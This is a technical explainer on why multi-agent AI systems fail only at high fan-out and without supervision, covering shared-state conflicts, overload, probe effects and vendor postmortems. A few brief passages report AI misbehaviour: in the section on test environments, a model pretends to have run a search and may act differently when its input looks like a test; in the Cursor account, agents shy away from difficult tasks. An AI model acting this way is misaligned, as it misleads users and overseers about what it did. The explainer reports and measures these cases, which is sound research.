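# Diagnosing AI agent failures that appear only when many agents run in parallel without supervision

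## What these failures are and what a diagnosis must explain

An AI agent is a large language model running in a loop with tools. When the model's output includes a request to search the web, edit a file or run a command, ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. Many systems now put several agents on one task. An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, splits the task, assigns the parts to other agents (sub-agents) and combines their results.

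Some multi-agent systems pass small tests and behave well while an engineer watches, then fail when dozens or hundreds of agents run unsupervised for hours. Engineers usually start debugging by shrinking the problem and watching it closely, but here both steps remove the conditions under which the fault occurs. Database and operating system developers have faced the same difficulty since at least the 1980s. They designed their methods for workers that run fixed code, and it is unclear how many of those methods still work when the workers are language models.

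Products now run many agents in parallel without supervision. InfoQ (2026) described a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the model writes its own orchestration script, runs sub-agents in parallel and checks their results. These tasks can last hours or days.

### One run from start to finish

Claude's Research feature is a well-documented example of the architecture. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) traces a query through it. One of the company's test queries asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500.

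The lead agent first plans its approach and saves the plan to external memory, so that the plan isn't lost if the lead's working text exceeds 200,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and the system cuts it off. It then creates sub-agents, usually three to five at once and more than ten for complex research. It gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. Each sub-agent has its own working text, runs three or more tools in parallel, evaluates the results, searches again and returns its findings. The lead waits for all of them to finish, combines the findings and decides whether to start another round. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

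On Anthropic's internal evaluation, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 percent. Running work in parallel also cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex queries. But multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as ordinary chats.

This system is fairly sheltered from these failures. Its sub-agents mostly read the web, so they seldom change anything another sub-agent depends on, and the lead waits for each set to finish, which gives the run regular synchronization points. Anthropic's engineers expected to drop this waiting eventually, and they warned that doing so would make it harder to coordinate results, keep state consistent and contain errors. Later products have moved in that direction. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, from May 2026, describes sub-agents that work in parallel on a shared filesystem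 and a lead that can check back with them mid-job.

### The basic terms

Fan-out is the number of sub-agents running at the same time on one task, so a lead agent with five search sub-agents running has a fan-out of five. Engineers can measure an agent's autonomy by its unsupervised stretch, which is the time, or the number of actions, between two points at which a person or a checkpoint can stop it. A sub-agent that makes fifteen tool calls before it reports back, and can't be interrupted in between, has an unsupervised stretch of fifteen actions.

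Shared state is anything one agent can change and another can read, such as files, databases, message queues, and the configuration of a group of servers. It includes a code repository to which fifty coding agents submit changes, but not the private text of each agent's session.

Interleaving is the order in which the actions of agents running at the same time take effect. For example, an agent may read a file just before or just after another agent edits it. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a case where this order alone produced a wrong result. Their two agents worked on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose programs are managed by the Kubernetes software. A faulty update had left three services running a bad image (a packaged version of a program). Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to copy whatever image one of the services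 was using to prepare a canary, a trial copy of that service that would later take a small share of live traffic.

Agent A listed the services. At 4.5 seconds B read the image, which was still the bad one, and at 6.1 seconds B created the canary from it. At 8.2 seconds A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary was still on the bad image. A's closing check listed the new canary, but A judged it to be outside the incident. The canary would have ended up on the good image if either agent had finished before the other began, because either B would have copied a repaired service or A would have found the canary and repaired it along with the other three. No alarm was raised because the canary was not yet taking traffic.

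Two agents were enough for this. Running more agents makes it more likely, because the number of pairs that could collide grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Five agents form 10 pairs, and eighty form 3,160. How many of those pairs touch the same state depends on the task.

Nondeterminism means that the same starting point can lead to different runs; given identical prompts, one research agent may search three sources and another ten. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace how this happens. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software that picks the token often draws at random. One different token can become a different search query or a different command. They treat the agent's work as a series of rounds. In round $r$ the model generates a text, $Y_r$, from everything the agent has to go on. The software reads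 an action, $A_r$, out of that text and carries it out, and whatever comes back, $O_r$, joins the material for the next round. What comes back depends on the action and also on the state of the outside world at that moment, $E_r$:

$$O_r = \mathcal{E}(A_r; E_r).$$

Fixing the random draws, the model, its input and the numerical details of the computation makes $Y_r$ repeatable, but not $E_r$. Hydari and Iqbal consider a single agent whose environment includes live databases and changing web pages. When many agents run together, $E_r$ also includes what the other agents have just done, so the interleaving of their actions is another source of nondeterminism, which fixing the random draws does not remove.

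### Bohrbugs, Heisenbugs and Mandelbugs

The vocabulary for faults that cannot be reproduced on demand comes from older systems. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Jim Gray (1985) studied seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 machines made by his employer, Tandem Computers, which specialised in fault tolerance. He guessed that several thousand bugs remained in Tandem's four million lines of code, but they caused very few outages. He thought this was because testing and use had already removed the bugs that fail every time. The remaining bugs appeared only in rare circumstances, such as an odd hardware condition, a full disk, or a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two parallel activities finishes first. Those circumstances have usually passed by the time the program is restarted and tries again.

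Gray called the repeatable kind Bohrbugs, after Niels Bohr's solid and simple atom, and the other kind Heisenbugs, after Werner Heisenberg, who formulated the uncertainty principle. He added that looking for a Heisenbug may disturb the situation just enough to make the bug disappear.

He did not invent the word, which was in print by 1983. The database researcher Bruce Lindsay, who said he was present when it was first defined, gave it a narrower meaning in ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Bruce Lindsay* in 2004. Lindsay used it for cases where the system is clearly misbehaving, but the problem goes away when someone turns on tracing or changes a setting to find out why. He said concurrent execution was often the reason.

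The difference between the two meanings affects how to read Gray's best-known number. He examined the error logs of a spooler, the program that queues print jobs, on several dozen systems. The spooler ran as pairs of processes. When one process detected a fault, it stopped and its partner retried the operation. If the partner also failed, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. He found one Bohrbug among 132 faults. This count measures how often a retry succeeds, not how often a fault escapes observation. It also covers only faults that the spooler detected, so a silent error like the bad canary would not have been logged.

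Mandelbug, named after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, is the later and broader term. It covers faults whose triggering conditions are so complex that the behaviour looks random, either because a long chain of events separates the cause from the visible failure or because the outcome depends on timing and on other programs. By this definition, Lindsay's Heisenbugs are one type of Mandelbug. Chillarege (2011), in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study*, estimated that Mandelbugs make up roughly 20 to 40 percent of bugs found in the field, far below the share suggested by Gray's spooler. His estimate is probably the safer starting assumption for a new agent system, which has not had the years of production use that Gray's argument relied on.

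A retry is also a less informative test when agents use language models. When Gray's spooler succeeded on the second attempt, the code was the same and only the circumstances had changed. When an agent succeeds on the second attempt, the agents' steps may have interleaved in a more favorable order, or the model may have sampled different tokens, and an engineer can't determine which from one successful retry.

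### Three facts and four candidate explanations

These failures appear when many agents run in parallel, occur with little supervision, and are absent when someone looks. A diagnosis must explain all three facts, but the evidence for them in agent systems is uneven.

The best measurements are of fan-out. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which swarms of 10 to 80 agents built a fantasy game in a shared repository over twelve hours. The share of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into the main version fell as the number of agents rose, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the model. It was steep for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose 80-agent swarms opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Newer models merged most of theirs, though Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by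 keeping to their own files.

The evidence on supervision mainly shows that problems accumulate as a run goes on. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a swarm at the coding-tool company Cursor that was asked to rebuild the SQLite database engine from its manual. With Grok 4.5 as the model, an older version of the swarm produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts (clashing edits to the same files) in under two hours, and the rate was still climbing when the team paused the run. A redesigned version produced fewer than a thousand in four hours. Neither Lin's experiment nor the fantasy game varied how often a person could step in, so neither separates the effect of supervision from that of running time.

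The third fact rests mostly on experience with older software, though the account by Anthropic's engineers of debugging their Research system loosely fits it. When they watched agents work step by step in a simulation, they immediately saw faults that still occur under observation. Some agents kept going after they had enough results, wrote long-winded queries or picked the wrong tools. But when users complained that agents missed obvious information, the engineers could not see why until they added tracing to the production system. Gray's argument about testing seems to apply here too. As a team fixes the faults it can see, the remaining faults are increasingly ones it can't see.

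Four explanations are worth separating.

Conflicts over shared state are the most natural cause to suspect because they fit all three facts. More agents means more collisions, a longer run leaves more time for a value to change after an agent has read it, and an observer who slows one agent down changes the order of events. The canary and the workers in Lin's swarm that overwrote each other's edits are both examples. Lyu and colleagues found that uncoordinated runs passed only 13 percent of trials on ten workloads in which agents contended for the same state.

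Overload occurs when demand exceeds what some component can serve, even without an unlucky ordering of events. Anthropic's researchers gave agents a job queue with limited capacity and no other means of coordinating. The agents set up programs that polled the queue thirty times a second, and one run ended with 2.4 million job requests and 117 accepted jobs. A small test would never reach the capacity limit. Gray likewise noted in 1985 that outages usually came at times of peak demand.

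A less obvious possibility is that the model's output varies with server load. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and Hydari and Iqbal list batch composition among the things that can slightly shift token probabilities, even before a token is randomly sampled. A system is batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of the other requests in its batch. A large swarm changes the batches its own requests land in, so in principle its agents could behave differently at full load than in a test. Hydari and Iqbal explain the mechanism but don't measure how often it changes what an agent does, and this is the most speculative of the four possibilities.

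Finally, agents may coordinate badly regardless of timing. In an early version of Research, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. They would have duplicated it even if the three had run one after another, with the same instructions and no view of each other's findings. Other cases are harder to classify. In an early run of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch (a separate line of work in the repository). They were copies of one model and tended to think alike, but they also all started at the same moment, and an agent that started later might have noticed that the name was taken.

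One run can contain several of these failures. Lin's older swarm produced three SQL packages because planners duplicated each other's designs, and its workers also destroyed each other's edits. Fixing one problem would not have fixed the other.

The engineer first confirms that the failure rate rises with the number of parallel agents and with how long they run unsupervised, and finds out why the failure disappears when the agents are watched. The engineer then tests for conflicts over shared state and for changes in what each agent receives under load. The remaining steps are to record a failing run in detail, replay it, trigger the same failure with only a few agents, locate the step or interaction that caused it, and check the repair at full load.

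## Confirming that the failure depends on fan-out and autonomy

When a system works with four agents and fails with fifty, the fault may already exist with four but be so rare that nobody has seen it. In that case, an engineer who looks for something that breaks between those two sizes won't find it. Before searching for a cause, it helps to know how quickly a rare conflict becomes common as agents are added.

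### How the chance of a conflict grows

Suppose each of $n$ agents reads some shared state, spends time $w$ deciding what to do, and then acts on what it read. If another agent changes that state in the meantime, the first agent acts on an outdated value (a stale read). Let $r$ be the rate at which one agent makes changes that conflict with another's reads.

During one agent's window of length $w$, any one of the others makes $rw$ conflicting changes on average. If those changes arrive at random and at a constant rate, the chance that none arrives is $e^{-rw}$. There are $n(n-1)$ ways to pair a reading agent with a writing agent, and the run is free of conflicts only if every pair is. Multiplying the chances together gives $e^{-n(n-1)rw}$, so the probability of at least one conflict is

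$$P = 1 - e^{-n(n-1)rw}.$$

For example, $rw = 0.0005$ if agents take one minute between reading and acting, and any one agent makes a change that conflicts with another given agent's reads about once every 33 hours. At that value, 0.6 percent of runs with four agents would contain a conflict, compared with about 71 percent of runs with fifty agents. If $w$ tripled to three minutes, the figure for fifty agents would rise to about 97 percent.

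Autonomy affects the formula through $w$. Checkpoints that make an agent reread the shared state limit $w$, because the agent can't act on anything it read before the checkpoint. A long unsupervised stretch has no such limit. Language models also make $w$ large. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model takes seconds to minutes to produce its output, while tool calls finish in milliseconds. If $r$ stayed the same and $w$ were ten milliseconds, fifty workers would have a conflict in only about 0.02 percent of runs. In the canary incident that Lyu and colleagues measured, agent A listed the services at least 3.7 seconds before its repairs.

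The value of $r$ depends on how much the agents' work overlaps. UT Austin's course slides *Parallel subagents* define two tasks as conflicting if either writes something that the other reads or writes. Agents' tasks often conflict under this definition because agents read so much. Lyu and colleagues note that agents search entire repositories and list whole namespaces, but that most of the resulting overlaps are harmless. For example, if one agent adds a line to a log that another has scanned, the second agent's plan is usually still sound. An estimate of $r$ should therefore count only the changes that would make another agent's action wrong.

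The derivation also makes three assumptions that do not hold in real runs. It assumes that each agent performs only one operation, a read followed by an action. If each agent performs $k$ operations, the exponent is $k$ times as large, and twenty operations each would raise the four-agent figure from 0.6 to about 11 percent. It treats conflicts as independent, although copies of one model tend to choose the same files and names. It also holds the rate constant, although agents that start together may write together. If agents work on the same files more often as the team grows, a value of $r$ from a small test will be too low for a large one. The formula therefore predicts the shape of the curve better than it predicts the failure rate of a particular system.

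### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

If a run fails with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^N$. An engineer who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure needs to bring that figure down to 0.05, which takes

$$N = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

runs. In the example above, that means about 500 runs with four agents and three with fifty.

| Agents | Runs with a conflict | Same, if $w$ triples | Runs needed to see one, at the original $w$ |
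|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 500 |
| 10 | 4.4% | 13% | 67 |
| 20 | 17% | 43% | 16 |
| 50 | 71% | 97% | 3 |

A team that completes twenty clean runs with four agents has learned very little, because it had an 89 percent chance of that result even with the fault present. Running the small test hundreds of times is rarely practical. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that one two-week project with sixteen agents cost just under $20,000, so repeating it 500 times would cost about $10 million.

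Intermediate sizes are more informative. Suppose a system fails in 71 percent of runs with fifty agents. If the cause is a conflict of this kind, and each agent does the same amount of work at both sizes, about 17 percent of runs with twenty agents should fail too. Twenty runs at that size would then all succeed only about 2 percent of the time, so if they do, the engineer should suspect a hard limit between twenty and fifty agents, such as a queue that overflows.

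### Varying fan-out and autonomy separately

Production runs usually differ from tests in several ways at once. Near the end of Carlini's project, for example, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. By then the code was large, sixteen agents were editing it, and the project was well into its two weeks. His account doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed to the failures.

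A factorial test checks whether the failure depends on fan-out and autonomy by running every combination of the two. An engineer could take a task with 200 parts, each needing about thirty actions, and run it with four agents and with fifty. At each team size, the engineer would set checkpoints every ten actions in some runs and every hundred in others. All four combinations should complete the same 200 parts, because a larger team that also did more work would have more chances to make any kind of mistake.

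If the total work is fixed, so that the agents share $K$ operations between them, each operation has a window in which $n-1$ other agents can interfere, and the exponent becomes $K(n-1)rw$. The exponent then grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents instead of with its square. With $K = 50$ and the earlier value of $rw$, four agents have a conflict in about 7 percent of runs and fifty agents in 71 percent. About forty runs with four agents would then be enough to see the fault.

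Four agents need more than twelve times as long as fifty to finish the same work, so the length of the run can't serve as the measure of autonomy. The engineer can use the interval between checkpoints instead, since it can be set independently of the number of agents. The checkpoints should be automatic and the logging identical in every run, so that the amount of observation stays the same. A run in which one agent does all the parts alone is also useful, because there are no other agents for it to conflict with.

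The results could follow several patterns:

- The failure rate rises with fan-out, and the checkpoint interval makes no difference. The cause could be overload or a poor division of the work. It could also be conflicts whose windows are much shorter than the interval, so that extra checkpoints don't shorten them.
- The rate rises with the interval, even for one agent. The fault probably lies within individual agents, which may drift from their instructions when they work for a long time.
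- The rate rises with both factors, and a single agent is unaffected. This is what conflicts over shared state would produce.
- Neither factor matters. The production system must differ from the test in some other way, such as its data, its tasks or whether anyone is watching.

When both factors matter, the expected number of conflicts per run is a better basis for comparison than the percentage of runs that fail. An engineer can estimate it as $-\ln(1-P)$. In the earlier example, tripling $w$ triples this number with either four or fifty agents, even though the failure rate rises by about one percentage point with four and 27 points with fifty. The larger rise in percentage points is therefore not evidence of a special effect at the peak. If the expected number of conflicts rises by a much larger factor with fifty agents than with four, the simple conflict model doesn't fit and something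 else is probably happening at high fan-out.

### Evidence from scaling experiments

No published study appears to vary fan-out, supervision and observation together. The closest studies vary the number of agents, and some also vary run length.

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for thirty algorithmic tasks equally among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents. Each agent saw only its own share and had to find the answer for the whole data set by exchanging messages or files. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent could collect everyone's partial results. In the hardest, such as sorting all the data, any agent might need information from any other. The baseline was a single agent with all the data, and the paper defined coordination cost as the fraction of that agent's success rate that the team lost.

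Two agents running GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, lost 15 percent on the easiest tasks and 49 percent on the hardest, while fifty agents lost 46 and 100 percent. The loss did not rise steadily, and on the easiest tasks it fell from 33 percent with ten agents to 24 percent with twenty. Some of this unevenness may be noise, because the researchers ran each configuration only once. DeepSeek-V3.1 did better than GPT-OSS-120B and the third model, Qwen3-Next-80B, but its overall success rate still fell from 61 percent with two agents to 19 percent with fifty. DeepSeek and Qwen have both since released newer models.

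These figures don't isolate fan-out, because the total amount of data grew with the team. The single agent's success on the easiest tasks also fell, from 97 percent with a two-agent team's data to 33 percent with a fifty-agent team's. *MECoBench* (2026) kept the step budget fixed while increasing the number of agents in a simulated physical environment from one to five. Performance generally improved at first and then declined.

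Silo-Bench's agents also worked in synchronized rounds, and messages arrived only in the next round. This removes most opportunities for a timing fault, yet the teams still failed. In 37 percent of the runs whose logs Liu and colleagues analyzed, an agent answered before it had heard from enough of the others. In 30 percent, the agents submitted different answers. Yang and colleagues add these figures and attribute 67.1 percent of the benchmark's failures to concurrency. That total is hard to accept because it counts the many runs with both problems twice, and because an agent that answers too early in synchronized rounds would probably do so at any speed. Forcing agents to wait for each other might well help, but these failures don't depend on an unlucky ordering of the agents' actions.

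*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed the usual obstacles to cooperation. Its agents took turns over twenty rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, each task required four pieces of information, and a public directory listed who held each piece. Sharing carried no penalty, and the instructions told every agent to maximize the group's revenue.

When the researchers went from ten agents to twenty, they reported a sharp drop in pipeline efficiency, which they define as the share of ready tasks that agents actually submit. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent, and for DeepSeek-R1 from 89.6 to 20.4 percent. But the two sets of figures measure different things. Those for twenty agents equal the number of completed tasks divided by 400, which is about the most that twenty perfectly cooperative agents could complete. Dividing by the maximum at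 both sizes gives a milder result:

| Model | Share of maximum, 10 agents | Share of maximum, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 20% |
| o3 | 17% | 18% |

DeepSeek-R1 dropped the most, but its output varied so much between runs that the size of the drop is uncertain. The other four models were o3-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have superseded all eight.

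Yadav and colleagues also ran ten agents for 10, 20 and 30 rounds. Nobody intervened, so the agents were unsupervised for the whole run. Longer runs were not consistently worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77 percent of the maximum in 10 rounds and 83 percent in 30, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 66 to 61 percent. They did not run the larger group for 30 rounds, so they did not test the conditions under which production systems seem to fail.

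A newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, shows a similar limit. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its own workspace and let the team share a message board. Scores were lower with 100 agents than with 64 on all four tasks where they tried teams that large. The agents could not overwrite each other's files, so lost updates don't explain the drop. The researchers think agents in large teams copy each other and settle on one solution too soon. However, they had only one or two runs per task at these sizes, and the largest teams also saw a shortened list of posts.

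On one of the tasks, Wang and colleagues compared two ways of using twelve agent-hours. Two agents working together for six hours scored 57.4 on average, and one agent working for twelve hours scored 52.7. The comparison holds total work fixed, as the factorial test requires. But each score was the best result so far in the run, so it could never fall, and the comparison could not show damage that builds up over time.

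*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in which a GPT-5.6 Sol lead directed 2, 4, 8 or 16 cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna workers. The teams had to rebuild programs from their executables and documentation. When the workers wrote code, results stopped improving after four workers. The workers rarely wrote to the same file, so edit conflicts don't explain the plateau.

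A separate comparison in the same study did find a timing problem. Leads that kept working while their sub-agents ran scored about 6 points lower than leads that waited. The leads that kept working often acted on partial results or ended the task before the sub-agents had finished. The gap closed when detailed instructions told the lead to collect every report first. These teams averaged only four or five workers, so this fault did not need high fan-out.

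Large teams don't always do worse. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), self-organizing groups of GPT-4.1-mini agents had an average quality score of 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256. But about 45 percent of the agents in the largest groups chose to sit out, so engineers measuring fan-out should count only the agents that are working.

### Cursor's locks and Anthropic's compiler

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an early team of agents with equal status at Cursor. They claimed tasks in a shared file, and a lock was supposed to let only one agent update it at a time. Agents held locks too long or did not release them. Some failed while holding a lock, and others changed the file without taking one. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting.

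A lock can cause a failure that depends on fan-out even when every agent uses it correctly. Suppose each agent needs the lock for 40 percent of its working time. The lock can then support at most 2.5 agents' worth of work ($1/0.4$), however many agents are running. With two agents the delay would be modest, but with twenty most would be idle. The cause is overload rather than a timing fault.

Cursor replaced the locks with a check that rejected an agent's write if the state had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. Cursor scaled to hundreds of agents only after dividing them into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which completed them. Lin later reported in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the system could coordinate thousands of agents and run continuously for a week. A system can evidently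 combine high fan-out with long runs. Newer versions have since replaced the models that Lin compared in the earlier account, including GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5.

The limits also changed with the surrounding software. Cursor's swarm peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved code changes) per hour on Git, the standard version control system, and about 1,000 per second on a system the company built for its agents. In the SQLite experiment, Cursor's redesign removed most of the merge conflicts even though the model was the same. Hyrax (2026), a secondhand account of that experiment, reports that the older swarm made 68,000 commits, or about one for every conflict. Engineers should therefore measure the failure curve again after any redesign, even if the model and the number of agents stay the same.

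Carlini's compiler project at Anthropic hit a different limit. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6, a since-superseded model, wrote a C compiler without active human supervision. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. This worked well while there were many separate failing tests. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one giant test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

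The test exposed only one bug at a time, so no interleaving of the agents' work would have given each of the sixteen a different bug to fix. An engineer who took the overwriting for a conflict over shared state might have made the locks stricter, but fifteen agents would then have waited while one fixed the bug.

Carlini changed the test to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the agents could narrow down which of those remaining files were responsible. Each agent could now fix different bugs in different files.

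A factorial test of the original setup would have found a problem that grew with fan-out, as it would for a timing fault. Repeated runs with only two agents would distinguish duplicated work from a timing fault. Two agents compiling the kernel would almost always duplicate each other's work, whereas a conflict as rare as the one in the earlier example would affect about one run in a thousand.

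## Finding out why the failure vanishes when watched

An engineer who knows that a failure gets worse as more agents run in parallel will usually turn on logging, add approval prompts, cut the number of agents and try again. If the failure then disappears, any of those changes could be the reason. The cause could also be less visible. The engineer's copy of the system may have different settings from the one in production, or the model may behave differently because something in its input looks like a test. The next step depends on the cause. Lighter logging helps if the original logging suppressed the failure, but it won't bring back a failure that disappeared because fewer agents were running.

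### Logging changes the timing

The probe effect is a change in a system's behaviour caused by the instruments measuring it. *A brief overview of the MAD debugging activities*, which describes tools for debugging parallel programs, treats the effect as unavoidable because any measuring tool influences its target. In concurrent software, the effect occurs mostly by changing the timing of operations. With synchronous logging, for example, a program writes each event to a log and waits for the write to finish before continuing. This delay can change which of two actions takes effect first.

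Logging may also make programs wait for each other. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) points out that when parallel parts of a program print to one console, the console can accidentally synchronize them. Asynchronous logging, which writes in the background, avoids most of the waiting. But Jarmak warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) that asynchronous logging can put records in the wrong order or lose the last ones in a crash.

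It is hard to predict whether logging will hide a fault or expose it. The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) notes that tracing can easily make a bug less likely to appear, but it also recommends adding delays to make one appear more often. In *On the Effect of Instrumentation on Test Flakiness* (2023), Rasheed, Dietrich and Tahir ran the tests of nine Java projects twenty times without monitoring tools and twenty times with each of five common ones, then counted the flaky tests, those whose results varied between runs. The tools made little difference for most projects. The main exception was CorfuDB, a distributed data store, which had 15 flaky tests without monitoring tools, 10 with one tool and 75 with another.

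In a Microsoft Azure project, the number of failing tests fell from 17 to zero when one tool was running. This could be chance rather than a Heisenbug, because failures there averaged less than one per run, so a single bad run could account for nearly all 17 tests. If one run in twenty is bad, another twenty will contain no bad run about 36 percent of the time. One of the effects that Rasheed and colleagues did confirm came from a monitoring tool occupying a network port that the test needed, not from timing.

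Ordinary logging is probably too fast to affect most conflicts between agents. In the canary incident, agent B read the bad image 3.7 seconds before agent A repaired it, so logging would have had to delay B by 3.7 seconds to change what it read. Writing a line to a local file usually takes less than a millisecond. Logging is more likely to explain why a failure vanishes if each event goes to a slow remote service, if all the agents share a logger that handles one event at a time, or if the conflict is between two fast commands.

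Logging can also change an agent's behavior without changing its timing. Jarmak notes that large logging payloads can affect token budgets and rate limits. If the engineer asks the agents to explain each step, the explanations become part of the model's input and may change its next action.

### Approval steps make agents take turns

Agent frameworks let developers pause an agent before a risky action. LangChain's *Interrupts* explains that the company's LangGraph framework saves the agent's state and waits indefinitely for a reply. Strands Agents, another framework, also stops the agent's loop until the user responds. This only delays the work when there is one agent, but when one person has to answer fifty, agents that used to act in parallel have to take turns.

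The queue also reduces how many agents work at once. Suppose each agent works for two minutes between prompts and the person needs ten seconds to answer one. The person can answer six prompts a minute, which is enough to keep about 12 agents busy. With 50 agents, about 38 are waiting at any moment.

That doesn't necessarily make conflicts rarer. If the prompt comes after an agent has read something and before it acts, the wait gives other agents more time to change what it read. A prompt before each change would not have prevented the bad canary, because B had already read the bad image when its prompt appeared. The conflict goes away if the person lets one agent finish reading and acting before another starts. Engineers often do this when they step through the agents' sessions one by one, and they may not notice that it serializes the run.

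Not every gate creates a queue. LangChain documents parallel branches that pause together and resume in a single call, and releasing them all at once could even make collisions more likely.

A person may also stop the failure by refusing a bad action. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but at that rate a run with a hundred prompts would still include about three refusals.

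### Smaller runs and different settings

Engineers often cut a run to a few agents so they can read all the output. In the earlier example, going from fifty agents to four would remove the failure almost every time, with or without logging.

A small copy of the system also lacks the load and outside services of the real one. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes an agent that investigated database incidents but could not observe the locks and open transactions that would have explained some of the faults. In one incident it had to write a small program that listed the live locks and ship it to production. The paper concludes that when a bug needs concurrent load and external systems to appear, the agent "must guess, ship, and watch". In four incidents, though, the agent did have access to the evidence against its wrong hypothesis.

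Even a full-sized test can differ from production in its prompts, model version, compiler options or experimental features. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took the opening parts of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used the replies to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attributed most of the error to differences between the test environment and production, and estimated that with a perfectly faithful environment their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The study covered single replies,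 and a test with many agents has to reproduce far more of the production environment.

### Two faults at Anthropic that testing missed

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two faults that appeared or disappeared depending on the test conditions. Neither was a multi-agent fault, but the accounts are useful here because the engineers recorded what made each fault disappear.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, when three overlapping bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. One affected how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Claude is too large for a single chip, so on Google's TPUs the software has to sort these probabilities across several chips.

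In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes dropped out of consideration, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to numerical precision. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens as most likely. In late August 2025, the engineers deployed a fix for the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed.

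But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

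Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen it. The engineers confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there. They never reproduced it in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change for that model too as a precaution. They then switched to an exact method, which was no longer much slower.

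Anthropic doesn't explain why the debugging tools made a difference. The fault involved a compiler, which may arrange a calculation differently when the operations around it change, so the debug version may have run different machine code. If so, a lighter logger would not have helped. The bug is also relevant to large swarms because it depended on batch size, which a swarm's own requests can affect. At some batch sizes it returned wrong results, a much bigger effect than the slight numerical shifts that occur in working servers without batch invariance.

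Another of the three bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, then 16 percent in the worst hour after a routine change in load balancing. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others saw none, and retrying within one session would have been a poor test for the bug.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes the later case. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made its previous edits. On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program cleared it again on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less memory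 of its reasons, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One was a change to message queuing that ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested external builds. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic has since decided to have more of its staff use the exact public build.

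This suggests that an engineer comparing a test system with production should list every difference, even those that look cosmetic. The trigger is also relevant to unsupervised work, because a session had to sit idle for over an hour, and engineers seldom leave one alone that long while testing.

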